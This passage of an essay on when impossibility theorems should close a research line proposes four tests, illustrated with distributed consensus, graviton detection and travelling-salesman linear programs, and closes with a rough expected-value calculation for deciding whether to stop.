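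The theorem rightly ended the search for a way to record transactions across an asynchronous network without any moment when one slow computer could hold up the rest indefinitely. Existing procedures all seemed to have such a moment, and Fischer and colleagues proved that every such procedure must. Designers could then stop trying to remove it and work on making it short.

### Tests for closing a line of research

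These cases suggest four questions to ask before a theorem ends a line of research:

1. Is the goal in the theorem the goal people have?
2. Do the premises have support apart from their use in the proof?
3. Have people tried the weaker versions?
4. What does continuing cost if the theorem is right, and what does stopping cost if it is wrong?

The theorem concerned agreement that can never stall, but the bank needed agreement that almost never stalls. Cuffaro's distinction between theories of nature and machines also separates two goals that are easy to confuse. Hossenfelder describes a case from gravity. Physicists have calculated that a detector the size of Jupiter would not register a single graviton in the lifetime of the universe, and that improving it would make it collapse into a black hole. That is a good reason not to build graviton detectors, but a weaker reason to give up testing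 quantum gravity, because some theories predict other effects, for example in gamma-ray bursts.

Some premises have much more support than others. Dardashti contrasts conservation of energy, which has evidence from across physics, with assumptions that theorists add only to make a derivation work. The consensus theorem's premises about timing are realistic for the worst networks but not for most. An engineer can measure a company's network to find out whether they fit it.

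For the third test, Lipton and Regan recommend finding out exactly what a theorem rules out (*No-Go Theorems*, 2013). They discuss the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. A linear program describes a problem by a list of simple inequalities, and computers can solve it quickly if the list is short. Several people tried to write the travelling salesman problem as a short linear program, but others proved that no such program exists.

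Lipton and Regan suggest two ways around this result. One is to use several short programs that together cover the problem. This fails because a standard construction by Egon Balas combines them into a single program that is still short. The other is to use an enormous program with a fast method of finding an inequality that a proposed answer violates. The theorem allows this, but such a method would prove that P = NP, so a researcher who takes this route knows how hard it is likely to be.

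Applying the last test requires rough numbers. Suppose that reaching a goal would be worth 1,000 years of one researcher's work, and that ten researchers could explore the remaining ways around a theorem in a year. If there is a 2% chance that one of these ways works, exploring them is worth 20 researcher-years on average and takes 10. Below 1%, it is worth less than the 10 researcher-years it takes, so stopping is right even though success is still possible. The chance usually falls as people try the obvious alternatives, so a theorem can become a good reason to stop after thirty years even if it was a poor one in its first year.

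Even then, a field loses little if a few stubborn people carry on, and it gains a great deal if one of them is right. But this is a reason to tolerate them only when failure is harmless. The circle squarers mostly wasted their own time, but a small chance of success doesn't justify letting a few enthusiasts continue research that could injure other people.
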